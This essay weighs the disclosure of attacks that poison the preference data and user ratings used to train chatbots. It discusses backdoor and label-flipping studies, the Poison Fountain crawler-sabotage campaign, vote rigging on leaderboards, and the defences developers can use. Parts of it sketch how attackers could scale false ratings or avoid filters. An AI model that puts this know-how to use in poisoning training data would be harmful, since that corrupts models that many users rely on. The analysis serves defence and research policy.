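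Researchers can reply that they can cut an embargo short and publish if attackers learn the method, as Blaze did with master keys. Carlini and colleagues could look for earlier attacks because the pictures were on the public web. But nobody outside a chatbot company can search its ratings, so a researcher would have to rely on the company to report that someone was already using the attack.

Waiting may also set researchers back less than they fear. Hilel and colleagues posted their paper in July 2025 and prepared a later version for a 2026 conference. A 90-day embargo starting that July would have delayed the first posting but still ended before the conference.

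Some companies will ignore a researcher's report. Hilel and colleagues mention no reply from the providers they contacted, and two of the ten picture datasets have no reported fix. A deadline ensures the public eventually learns of the weakness, but it can't make a company repair anything. An independent panel could put more pressure on a company that wrongly rejects a report, but companies would first have to agree to the panel, and those most likely to ignore researchers have the least reason to agree.

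Researchers may also fear that a company will sue them or close their accounts. A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against people who follow agreed rules for good-faith research. Longpre and colleagues call this protection essential. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by some of the same researchers, includes it in a plan for outsiders to report flaws. Anonymous reporting protects academics less, because they usually publish the work under their own names a few months later.

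Legal protection would be especially useful for research on user ratings. To find out whether false ratings can change a commercial chatbot, an outsider would have to submit some, which could break the company's rules and affect the answers that other people get. A safe harbour would deal with the rule-breaking but not the effect on other people. The company could avoid both problems by running the test on a private copy of its model. A researcher who reports the attack privately can ask for that test and, if the company agrees to release the result, publish it along with the attack.

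## Whether attackers gain from publication

An embargo protects people only if attackers would learn something useful from the paper. They might learn a method they couldn't have worked out themselves. Or they might learn only that an attack is practical, which could be enough to make someone with a grudge try it. Withholding the code makes a method harder to copy, but the headline result can still encourage people who don't have the code. This seems to have happened with a campaign that began in January 2026.

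### Poison Fountain

AI companies collect much of their training text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. Poison Fountain asks website owners to feed those crawlers faulty data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisers wrote on their website that they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They supply code with logic errors and other bugs, in what they call a practically endless stream.

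Only one anonymous source links the campaign to published research. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reported that the 250-document study had inspired the campaign, and that the source worked for a major US technology company. The source claimed that the other members worked for major US AI companies too.

If this account is right, the organisers adopted the study's conclusion but little of its method. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed a trigger phrase, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, so its organisers can infer almost nothing from the figure of 250 documents about how much faulty code they would need. A rare trigger phrase hardly appears elsewhere in the training text, so nothing there contradicts the poisoned documents, but working code from all over the web contradicts faulty code. The Register blurred this difference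 when it described the study as showing that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". Poison Fountain also offers an endless supply of poisoned documents, which its organisers wouldn't need if they believed 250 were enough.

The study probably encouraged the organisers, but people were already sabotaging crawlers before it came out. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025) described traps for AI crawlers in January, nine months before the study. Artists had software that hides disruptive data in their pictures. Some website operators also have a practical motive, because crawlers overload their servers. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a program that feeds crawlers nonsense, meant to make them too expensive to run. Some of Poison Fountain's supporters would presumably have joined one of these efforts if nobody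 had published the study.

The figure has since spread well beyond the research community. In December 2026, Anand's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* still warned business readers that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. Someone who reads only that sentence is encouraged to try an attack but doesn't learn the limits of the experiment.

No measured effect of the campaign on a trained model appears to have become public by December. Outsiders would struggle to measure one, because they would need to know whether a company had kept the faulty code and how its model would have performed without it. Landymore wrote in January that it remained to be seen how many websites would take part and whether companies could easily filter the data out. Any effect might also fade. A researcher quoted by Nolan (2025) in Fortune had preliminary evidence that further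 training on clean, curated data weakens the effects of earlier poisoning.

Other activists have produced visible results, though apparently not changes in a trained model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January. Misinformation groups like this one once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

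The chatbots probably found the journalist's page by searching the web. Schneier's title calls the trick poisoning training data, but companies don't normally retrain their leading chatbots overnight. The trick needed no technical research, and it worked faster than poisoning a model's training could.

### Votes and ratings in real systems

Search summaries and web pages are not preference data. There is no well-known confirmed case of an attacker corrupting the reward model behind a deployed chatbot through user ratings or dishonest annotators. The closest thing outsiders can study is a public ranking of models.

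Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, see two answers without the names of the models that wrote them and vote for the one they think is better. The site ranks models by these votes. Two teams examined it in January 2025.

In an offline simulation, a team from Google and four universities found that about a thousand votes could promote a chosen model or demote a rival on Chatbot Arena if the site had no protection against bots. They reported this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) and worked with the site's developers on defences that make the attack more expensive. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes could be enough. Its researchers deliberately kept their votes off the live site.

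The later paper *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) used more than 100,000 LMArena preferences to study a method from earlier research that recalculates the ranking after every vote, and a new shortcut that avoids most of that computation. Poison Fountain's organisers don't seem to have received this kind of technical help. All three papers show what an attacker could do to a ranking, but their experiments can't show how often anyone has done it.

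A ranking is also an easier target than a reward model. The ranking's operator publishes the results, so an attacker can see whether the votes are working. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers gets no such feedback until the company releases a new model, and perhaps not even then. A developer whose model rises in a ranking may gain customers.

The same secrecy could hide a successful attack from everyone else. Companies don't publish their users' ratings, and outsiders rarely get to examine a commercial reward model. If a chatbot started recommending a bad product, the cause might be a dishonest rating, a misleading web page or an ordinary mistake. Even OpenAI, with its own records, could give only an early assessment of how much user ratings had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. A company that found an attack might not announce it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence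 that nobody has tried.

### Attacks on published software flaws

Software researchers have better data because they can set up decoy computers called honeypots. These have no legitimate users, so almost any attempt to connect to one is an attack. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used records from 14 honeypots, covering nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The study covered 328 software flaws picked at random from a public database and counted the attempts to exploit each one. Some flaws were still secret when the study began, others were public but had no patch, and most had a patch.

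Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks in those weeks. The researchers estimated the effect of publication by comparing changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones. They also ran a regression comparing each flaw with itself as its status changed. The table gives the estimated change in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing a flaw without a patch | Patching a flaw that is already public |
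|---|---|---|
| Changes between periods, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| The same, with one sign corrected | +0.25 | About 0 |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The second row corrects what seems to be a mistake in the printed calculation. Between the third and fourth periods, average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the researchers entered this as a rise of 1.96. Reversing the sign removes the apparent benefit of patching and cuts the estimated effect of publication by two-thirds, to less than the standard error of 0.33 that they reported for the original figure.

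Arora and colleagues also fitted a model that accounts for how long a flaw has been public. In that model, attacks jump when someone publishes a flaw without a patch and then decline. The model also estimates that patching a known flaw cuts attacks by about 31 a day. That can't be true of a typical flaw, because published flaws without a patch averaged only 0.45 attacks a day. The study somewhat supports the idea that publication attracts attackers, but its estimates are too unstable to show how many.

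The study also found that attackers took an average of 40 days to strike after someone published a flaw without a patch, but only 16 days when a patch came out too. The researchers think attackers learn from the patch, because it shows what the software maker changed.

A later study with far more data, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. It used 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, spread attacks faster and exposed a larger share of the firms to them. The effect was stronger when researchers were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because security staff were busy.

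The total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure. In a summary for LSE Business Review, the two researchers write that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They take this as a sign that firms put defences in place faster and attackers moved on, so they don't think their results show that limited disclosure is better.

Paying for private reports seems to slow attackers down. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, used two years of alerts to study programs that buy information about flaws from researchers. Attackers took longer to exploit flaws reported through these programs, and the number of alerts fell. The chance that someone would eventually exploit a flaw didn't fall in this analysis, but it did in a later version.

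The evidence on patching speed is mixed. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work, co-written by two of them, which found that early disclosure made software companies release patches sooner. The blog The Shape of Code (2016) replotted that team's data for 2001–2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 exploited flaws and found that publishing working attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and didn't make companies hurry. Because they studied only exploited flaws, they can't show how often early publication did no harm.

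### From software to preference data

The finding most likely to carry over from software is that publication makes attacks start sooner. People who read about a weakness can act on it whether it is in a program or a training method. It is less clear that the attacks would also end sooner. Software attackers give up when their attempts stop working, which they can see immediately. Someone submitting false ratings may not know for months whether the ratings had any effect, and so may keep submitting them after the company has started filtering them out.

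A criminal who breaks into an unpatched computer does the damage immediately, but false ratings do nothing until the company trains on them. If the company builds a filter before its next training run, it can remove false ratings it has already collected. If it trains first, the effect may last until it retrains the model, even if the attackers stopped long ago. An early burst of attacks could therefore be harmless or unusually harmful, so counting attacks wouldn't measure the harm.

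Attackers probably learn less from patches in this setting than they do in software. A software company has to send its patch to customers, which lets attackers reverse-engineer it, whereas a chatbot company can filter ratings on its own servers, where nobody outside sees the filter.

Another limit of the honeypot study, which Arora and colleagues acknowledge, is that decoys can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation or carried out by its employees. The data mostly record people attacking whatever computers they can find, so they are a poor guide to what a dishonest annotator or a foreign government would do.

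### A user, an annotator and a state

Arora and colleagues also wrote down a simple model of attackers, which is more useful here than their estimates. In slightly simplified notation,

attacks = N × m × k × F.

N is the number of potential attackers, m is the share who know about the weakness, and k is the most attacks each can carry out. An informed attacker finds attacking worthwhile if getting a working method costs less than k(vq − c), where v is the value of a success, q is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and c is the cost of an attempt. F is the share of informed attackers who meet this condition.

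Publication raises m, and a detailed paper can make a working method easier to develop. A striking headline raises the attacker's estimate of q, which may have happened with Poison Fountain. But a paper doesn't give anyone more accounts or a reason to attack.

Suppose a company has 10,000 potential attackers, each able to submit 200 false ratings. If 1% know about the attack and a tenth of those think it is worthwhile, the company receives 2,000 false ratings. If a paper raises the share who know to 5%, the company receives 10,000. If nobody thinks the attack is worthwhile, the paper doesn't add any false ratings.

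Ordinary users already have access and mainly lack evidence that the attack works. Hilel and colleagues' paper provides some, at least for small models, so ordinary users gain more from publication than other attackers do. Most have little reason to attack, but some do, including activists and people who want to promote a product.

Activists could also share the work of submitting ratings. If 1% of the Reddit group's 46,000 followers took part, each would need to submit about 217 ratings to make up 10% of a million rated conversations, roughly a day's work at the pace estimated for GPT-5. Followers might not take part, and the company might notice or ignore their ratings. Hilel and colleagues had posted their paper six months before Poison Fountain began, but the organisers still chose web pages. The 250-document study was more recent and had a simple number that journalists could repeat.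 Publicity may matter more to this kind of attacker than how easy the attack is.

A paid annotator knows that the votes will train a model and doesn't need a paper to vote dishonestly. Methods for choosing the most damaging comparisons are of limited use to an annotator, who sees only the comparisons the company assigns. Annotators mainly lack a motive, because they would lose their jobs if caught and gain nothing from a corrupted model unless somebody paid them. A paper could help the person paying more than the annotator, by indicating how many annotators to bribe.

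A state can hire researchers to repeat the experiments on open models, so publication saves it some time but probably doesn't give it a new ability. It may have a strong motive, such as changing how a chatbot describes a war or a border. The difficulty is getting access. It would have to run many accounts undetected, place or bribe annotators, or break into the company, and attack papers don't help much with any of these. It could also put its own version of events on web pages, as the journalist did with the hot dogs.

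| Attacker | Main limit | What a paper adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Knowing whether the attack works, then the number of ratings | A reason to try and a rough number |
| Paid annotator | Motive | Little, though it may help someone planning a bribe |
| State | Access to enough of the data | Some saved research time |

These judgements about annotators and states are based on the access each attack needs, not on recorded cases. Good evidence that a state had copied a published attack on preference data would count strongly against the judgement in the last row.

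### Counting attempts before and after

A company that collects ratings could test whether publication brings more attacks. It could search its records for conversations in which a user coaxed the model into a falsehood and then approved the answer, and compare how many occurred before and after Hilel and colleagues posted their paper in July 2025.

The company would have to use the same detector before and after publication. Otherwise the count could rise because the company had learned from the paper what to look for. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years, so it may be able to run the same detector on old data. The company would also need a comparison, because abuse of every kind might be increasing as more people use chatbots. Arora and colleagues used secret flaws as their comparison. A chatbot company could use a similar attack that researchers had reported privately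 but not yet published.

A small effect would take time to see. Suppose the company finds 20 attempts a month before publication and 25 afterwards. In a single month, a difference of 5 could easily be chance. Over a year on each side, the totals would be 240 and 300. If the attempts were independent, the difference of 60 would be more than twice the typical random variation of about 23.

A clear rise in attempts at the published attack, with no similar rise for the unpublished one, would be good evidence that attackers gain from publication. If several well-publicised papers produced no rise, the case for withholding details to stop ordinary users would be much weaker. If attempts did rise, the company would still have to find out whether the extra ones changed its model. It could do this by training one copy with the suspicious ratings and one without them, then comparing the two. Neither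 test would reveal much about a careful state or a bribed annotator, whose ratings might look like everyone else's.

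## Whether defenders can act on what is published

Publishing an attack protects people only if developers can build and use a defence that works. By the earlier calculation, a paper that doubles the number of attackers does more good than harm only if the defence stops more than half of all attacks. Researchers have tested several defences on preference data. Most do badly when the attacker chooses carefully which votes to change, and some discard the opinions of honest people with unusual tastes.

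### Looking for the bad votes

Wu and colleagues tried four existing defences against their own label-flipping attacks, which other researchers had designed for models that sort things into categories or predict numbers. Two look for unusual records and delete them. The spectral method compares numerical summaries of the records, while Meta-Sift needs repeated rounds of training. The third, a loss-based method, trains a reward model, deletes the votes that fit it worst, and trains a second model on the rest. The fourth, ALIBI, keeps every record but adds random noise to the labels to limit the influence of any single vote, then uses Bayesian statistics to correct for the noise.

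Meta-Sift was too slow to run on the language model. The other three had these effects.

| Setting | Spectral method | Loss-based method | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 0.3% of labels flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped with two robots out of three |
| Atari games | Mostly ineffective | Some effect | Some effect, the most consistent |
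| Product reviews, 10% flipped | Little effect | Little effect | Cut success from 100% to about 60% (promotion) or 40% (demotion) |

On the product reviews, ALIBI stopped about 40% of the attacks that promoted a target and 60% of those that demoted one. It had no effect on the language model attacks, even though the attacker flipped far fewer labels.

The ten-vote example suggests why the loss-based method might fail. After the attacker reverses three votes, six of the ten favour answer B, and the reward model learns to score B higher. The four honest votes for A then fit the model worst, so the defence would delete them first.

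To use the loss-based method, a defender must also guess how many labels the attacker flipped. Wu and colleagues deleted 1.5 times the true number, or about 135 votes for 90 flipped labels. Even if the method had found all 90, it would also have deleted about 45 honest votes. These would be the honest votes the model predicted worst, many of them probably from people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

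A simpler reward model can be harder to poison. On the product reviews, the attacker had to flip 10% of the labels to reach 100% success against a linear model, compared with 5% against a neural network. The linear model was almost as accurate on test comparisons, at 91.5% against 92.3% for the network. However, a linear model is probably too simple to score a chatbot's answers, and shrinking a larger model doesn't seem to help. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried a reward model with 770 million parameters instead of 3 billion, and it was still vulnerable.

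### Separating and diluting the data

Developers who can't spot poisoned records can still limit how far the poison spreads. In the attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the language model learned to imitate the preferred answers in a poisoned dataset, and the reward model learned from the comparisons in the same dataset. The language model then generated 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. The effects of the poison reinforced each other, because the language model kept generating praise for Coca Cola and the reward model kept selecting it.

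To test the effect of separate data, the researchers had a clean reward model choose among answers from the poisoned language model. At first the clean model chose few answers that mentioned the target, although the poisoned reward model preferred them. The clean model chose them often only in later rounds, when most of the available answers mentioned the target.

This was a simulation, because the researchers never trained a language model on the clean reward model's choices. It may understate the benefit of separation, because the later answers came from a language model that had already trained on the poisoned reward model's choices. A developer with separate data might never have reached that stage. But separation protects well-known names less. The researchers estimated that an attacker who poisons only the reward model can still succeed if the clean language model already mentions the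 target in more than about 5% of its answers.

Later experiments partly support the idea. When Sanderson and colleagues trained with PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data failed. They also tried fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO. When the DPO data were clean, the DPO stage suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning so well that a poisoned reward model could no longer revive it.

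Developers who use only DPO gain less from separation, since they have no reward model to protect and poisoning 2% of preferences was enough on its own for an attack to succeed. For everyone else, the main cost is a second dataset from a different source. Small teams often can't afford one and rely on a single public dataset. Separation is fairer to minorities than deleting unusual votes, because it doesn't discard anyone's opinion.

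Adding more ordinary feedback helps less. In the July 2025 version of their study, Hilel and colleagues did 240 training runs on each of several mixes of malicious and ordinary feedback. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 malicious ones raised the rate at which the model chose a false headline from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the rate rose from 32% to 73%. The extra ordinary examples cut the malicious share from a third to 9%, but the attack was still about 70% as effective.

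That test may have been unfavourable to the defence. The ordinary examples were mostly about other subjects, and the model had already trained on the dataset they came from, so it had little new to learn from them.

### Training methods that tolerate flipped labels

Defenders can also accept that some votes are wrong and change the training method so that those votes do less damage. *CompassDPO* (2026) compares several variants of DPO designed for this, using the same safety dataset as Wu and colleagues, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips, while the older variants cDPO and rDPO got worse more slowly. The paper's new method did best at every level. It weakens updates that conflict with the model's current preferences and stops a few extreme examples from dominating.

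Random flips don't simulate an attack well, though, because mistakes scattered over thousands of subjects mostly cancel out, while an attacker aims every flip at the same target. The 0.3% attack on this dataset used about 90 chosen labels, and a 10% random test flips about 3,000, so a method could pass the random test and still fail against the much smaller attack. Weakening updates that conflict with the model's existing preferences also reduces the influence of honest people who disagree with the majority, because their votes conflict with those preferences too.

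*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* deals with deliberate flips. Its method relies on some arithmetic about DPO for a simplified model, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the difference between the features of the winning and losing answers, and p the probability that the training formula currently gives to the recorded choice. An honest vote pushes the model's weights by β(1 − p)v. If the attacker flips the vote, the push becomes −βpv. Subtracting one from the other gives

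β(1 − p)v − (−βpv) = βv.

The p cancels, so the damage from a flip doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. With β set to 1 and p at 0.7, the honest push is 0.3v and the flipped one is −0.7v. With p at 0.9, they are 0.1v and −0.9v. The difference is v in both cases. A defender can therefore rank every comparison before training starts by the damage a flip could do, without knowing which votes are dishonest. The first version of the defence deletes the K most dangerous comparisons, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

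The researchers tested both on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 48,000 of them, or 30%, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far the model's preferences among 100 candidate answers departed from those of a model trained on clean data.

| Attack | No trimming | Deleting | Reducing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the most dangerous comparisons | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
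| Steers the model towards a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

Deletion nearly defeated the first attack, but that attack flipped the same comparisons that the defence deletes. The second attack is a better test, and deletion reduced its damage by only 9%. All three figures in that row include an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model. In further tests on three datasets, the versions with this penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack, which is a serious drawback because the attacks that should worry developers most flip 5% of labels or fewer.

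The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because its limit on the error is never lower than the limit with no defence. Without a defence, K flips can move the average update by at most the sum of the K largest danger scores, divided by the number of comparisons. The paper's general formula for the worst case with deletion contains that same sum, to cover the honest data that deletion may discard, and adds two more terms. The actual error can still be smaller with deletion, as it was in the experiments, and the researchers say that the bound doesn't rank the methods.

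This defence handles honest minority votes better than most defences do. A pair's danger score is the same whichever answer won, so a minority vote is no more likely to be deleted than a majority vote on the same pair. But the defence discards comparisons between very different answers, where people's choices may be most informative.

It is also a clear case of attack research leading to a defence. The arithmetic comes from an attack paper that Chenye Yang and colleagues published earlier in 2026. Yang is first author on the defence paper and appears to have led the attack paper too, so the team might have found the defence without publishing the attack. Publishing the defence also carries a risk, since an attacker with a copy of the dataset could calculate which comparisons the developer will delete, then flip different ones.

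Findings conflict on which training method developers could choose to resist poisoning from the start. The experiments with backdoors found DPO easier to poison than PPO. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* finds in theory that the further the attacker's goal is from the starting model, the more strongly DPO limits the model's movement toward that goal compared with RLHF. The theory assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and can write any comparison they need, so it is a weak basis for choosing a method.

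### More voters and limits on accounts

Wu and colleagues didn't test their advice to use many annotators and majority votes, but their example of 70 annotators, four of them dishonest, shows how much it could help. If one randomly chosen person judges each comparison, the dishonest annotators decide 5.7% of them. If three people vote and the honest ones always agree, the dishonest annotators win only when they hold at least two of the votes, which happens in 0.7% of comparisons. With five voters, that share falls to 0.07%.

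However, honest annotators don't always agree. Suppose 70% of them prefer A. A panel of three honest annotators then picks B about 22% of the time. If one of the three is replaced by someone who always votes for B, the panel picks B 51% of the time.

Majority voting also hides honest disagreement. When 30% of people prefer B, single votes produce a gap of 0.85 between the scores, as in the ten-vote example. Majority votes from panels of three produce a gap of 1.29, so the reward model overstates how much people agree. With very large panels, the 30% would almost vanish from the data. A developer could keep every vote instead of just the winner, but then the dishonest votes would count too. Three votes per comparison also cost about three times as much as one.

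Checking annotators individually takes less work, but a careful attacker would be hard to catch. If 70 people share 330,000 comparisons equally, each judges about 4,700. If honest annotators disagree with the majority 30% of the time, each does so about 1,400 times, with a standard deviation of about 31. An attacker who reverses 1% of their votes adds at most 47 disagreements, and about one honest annotator in 15 would have that many extra by chance. A sincere annotator with unusual tastes, who disagrees 35% of the time, would have about five times as many extra disagreements as the attacker. Test questions with known answers don't solve this, because the attacker can answer them honestly.

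A limit on ratings per account would make attacks by ordinary users harder. If a company used at most 20 ratings from each account in a training run, an attacker who wanted to have 200 used would need ten accounts, though that might take only ten email addresses. The limit treats all opinions alike, but it reduces the influence of honest people who rate a lot of answers. Hilel and colleagues didn't test such a limit, so it is unclear how low it would have to be.

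Companies can also keep a record of where each rating came from and which training run used it. A company that catches one of an attacker's ratings could then find and remove the others, though the record wouldn't stop an attack. A company that removes users' names for privacy could replace each name with a random code that still links that person's ratings.

### Why repair is harder than patching

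Developers cannot repair a poisoned model by replacing faulty code, as they would with a software patch, because the malicious votes changed the same weights as the honest ones. They do have several partial remedies.

| Remedy | What it deals with | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Filter new data | Later malicious votes | Whatever the model has already learned |
| Train further on clean data | The visible bad behaviour | A hidden backdoor |
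| Return to an earlier model | Everything learned since then | Poison from earlier updates |
| Retrain without the bad records | The effect of those records | The effect of records the company missed |
| Withdraw a public dataset | New downloads from the official source | Existing copies, and models trained on them |

Further training on clean preference data is cheaper than retraining from scratch, but in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues it only made the backdoor dormant. A separate reward model then gave similar scores to answers with and without the trigger phrase, so even a developer who knew the phrase could have missed the backdoor.

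Going back to an earlier model is the fastest remedy. In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back an overly flattering GPT-4o update within days. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows that a company can quickly undo a training mistake when it still has the previous model and runs the service on its own servers. A rollback is easier than a software patch in that users don't have to install anything.

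Rolling back to an earlier version worked for GPT-4o partly because the flattery was easy to see once the model was in use. A false claim about one small company might go unnoticed for a year, while the developer trained several new versions on top of the poisoned one. The developer could then test each stored version to find the last one that answered correctly, but returning to it would mean losing a year of improvements. For a single false claim, most companies would probably prefer to block the answer and remove the bad ratings before the next training run.

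Public datasets are the hardest to repair. The maintainer can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone delete the old one or retrain a model that used it. Nobody has a list of those users, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them. This is a strong reason to publicly identify the bad records, even for someone who would withhold the method that produced them.

### Whether developers have changed anything

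No major developer has made a well-known public statement that it changed how it collects or filters preferences because of a published attack. Hilel and colleagues contacted providers but report no changes. Baumgärtner and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, don't say whether Google adopted their idea of using separate data for the two models. The GPT-4o rollback can't be credited to the attack through user ratings, since OpenAI withdrew the update about two months before the paper on that attack appeared.

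This silence is only weak evidence that nothing changed. Describing a filter helps attackers avoid it, and a company that already had a good one had nothing to change. But people who claim that publication helps defenders need some evidence that defenders acted, and they don't yet have it for commercial chatbots. The makers of the image datasets, by contrast, published hashes that anyone can check.

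Other researchers' response is easier to see. Besides the robust versions of DPO, *SAFER* lists methods called COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, which clean preference data using rules of thumb or several models together. Most of this work still consists of experiments on public data.

Developers can act on some attack papers even when the papers offer no tested defence. Sanderson and colleagues published their code without a defence and called for others to develop one. They argue that their results help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to think about the whole training process and attackers could already use the separate techniques. This argument is partly convincing. A developer who reads the paper learns to test attacks on several training stages together instead of one at a time, and can start immediately. But an attacker also learns that two weak attacks can combine into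 a strong one.

### A test with planted ratings

A company could find out how much a published attack improved its defences by attacking a private copy of its system. It would add 200 malicious ratings made by the published method to a set of real ones, then run both the filter it used before the paper appeared and the one it uses now. If the old filter caught 20 and the new one 150, the defence has improved, and the company's internal records could show whether the paper prompted the change. If both caught 150, the company had little to learn from the paper.

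It would then have to train models on what the filters let through, because 50 remaining ratings might still be enough to plant the claim. The fairest test would also give the attacking team a description of the new filter and time to adapt, since publication is much less beneficial if the defence works only until attackers hear about it.

The company should also count the honest ratings it loses. Suppose the filter catches 150 malicious ratings but wrongly rejects 1% of a million honest ones, or 10,000. Less than 2% of the ratings it rejects are then malicious. Losing 10,000 honest ratings at random would hardly affect the model, but if they all came from speakers of one dialect, or from people who hold one unpopular view, the loss could change the model's answers to those people more than the attack would have.

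## What conferences, companies and laws ask of researchers

Most of the rules written for researchers come from conferences, because researchers who find an attack usually want to publish it at one, and reviewers may reject a paper whose authors warned nobody. The EU AI Act mentions data poisoning, but it binds developers rather than researchers. Companies decide which reports of attacks to accept.

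### Conference rules

USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, has more detailed rules on disclosure than the machine learning conferences. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX expected researchers to disclose a weakness as soon as they discovered it, unless they had strong reasons to wait, because attackers might find the same weakness independently and developers need time to respond. Reviewers could reject a paper if its authors had told nobody before submitting it and gave no convincing argument for the delay. Authors also had to state whom they had told and what the outcome was. Under these rules, Hilel and colleagues would have had to say more than that they had contacted major providers.

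The rules for the 2027 conference are looser. USENIX's preliminary call for papers strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples, and doesn't repeat the warning about undisclosed weaknesses. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds, so authors who told nobody about a weakness risk rejection even if they haven't clearly broken a rule. CCS, another large security conference, told its 2026 authors to follow the USENIX guidelines for that year.

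The conference calendar leaves enough time for the usual 90-day embargo. Papers in the first round for 2027 were due on August 25, 2026, and the final versions are due on January 14, 2027. If the authors told a company about an attack on the day they submitted, it would have at least 142 days before the conference published the paper. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold the paper back until the conference opens on August 11, 2027. But they can post a preprint at any time, so the company gets this time only if they choose to wait.

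USENIX wants authors to share their code and data, but accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to make them public. Authors can show the material to reviewers in confidence and never release it. This answers one objection to withholding code, because the reviewers can still check the results. However, researchers who want to use the code to build a defence don't get access to it.

In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, tells anyone who exposes a security vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. This works for a fault in a named product, but not for a flaw in a training method such as DPO, which has no owner. The rule also gives the company a lot of control, since the company's procedures may set no deadline.

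NeurIPS also requires enough information for others to reproduce the results. A description of the code can be enough, so the rule doesn't force authors to release an attack. Authors who submit incomplete code have to explain why. The handbook's list of possible reasons, which isn't meant to be complete, includes special hardware and proprietary software but not the danger of misuse.

ICML, another machine learning conference, adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code and refers authors to that code for a fuller version. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but not to discuss at length speculative misuse of a general-purpose method. A theoretical paper about DPO might qualify for that exception, but an attack paper could hardly do so, because its misuse is easy to foresee.

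The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs many of the main conferences on language technology. ACL's *Code of Conduct* adopts the 2018 ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, which says that computing professionals should avoid harm and report signs of risk in computer systems. That code is general and sets no timetable for disclosing an attack. Authors also fill in a checklist that covers the potential impact of their work. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that readers would see the completed checklist alongside each accepted paper, and warned that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

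General rules leave a lot to the authors' judgement. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) compares much of the research on attacking language models to the work of "gray hat" hackers, who probe systems without permission and decide for themselves what is ethical. Most of these researchers have no mandate from the companies whose models they study and aren't directly accountable to the people a security breach would hurt. The paper's review of the field found gaps in how researchers limit harm and disclose weaknesses.

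### Whether companies accept these reports

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards people for reporting AI risks that may not count as ordinary security flaws. The announcement covers hijacked AI agents and leaks of the company's confidential information, among other things, but doesn't mention poisoned training data or poisoned feedback.

Two parts of the programme might still cover such attacks. OpenAI accepts reports about people bypassing its controls on automated use or manipulating the signals it uses to decide which accounts to trust. That would cover an attacker who uses hundreds of fake accounts to rate answers, but not a person who rates false answers by hand from one real account. The company will also consider other flaws case by case if they directly harm users and have a specific remedy. A limit on ratings per account is a specific remedy, but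 direct harm is much harder to show because an outsider's evidence will probably come from a small open model.

OpenAI also requires some attacks on agents to work at least half the time. A researcher can show that an attack meets this standard by running it 20 times in an afternoon. Measuring the success rate of a poisoning attack requires training a new model for each attempt, and only the company can do that with its own product.

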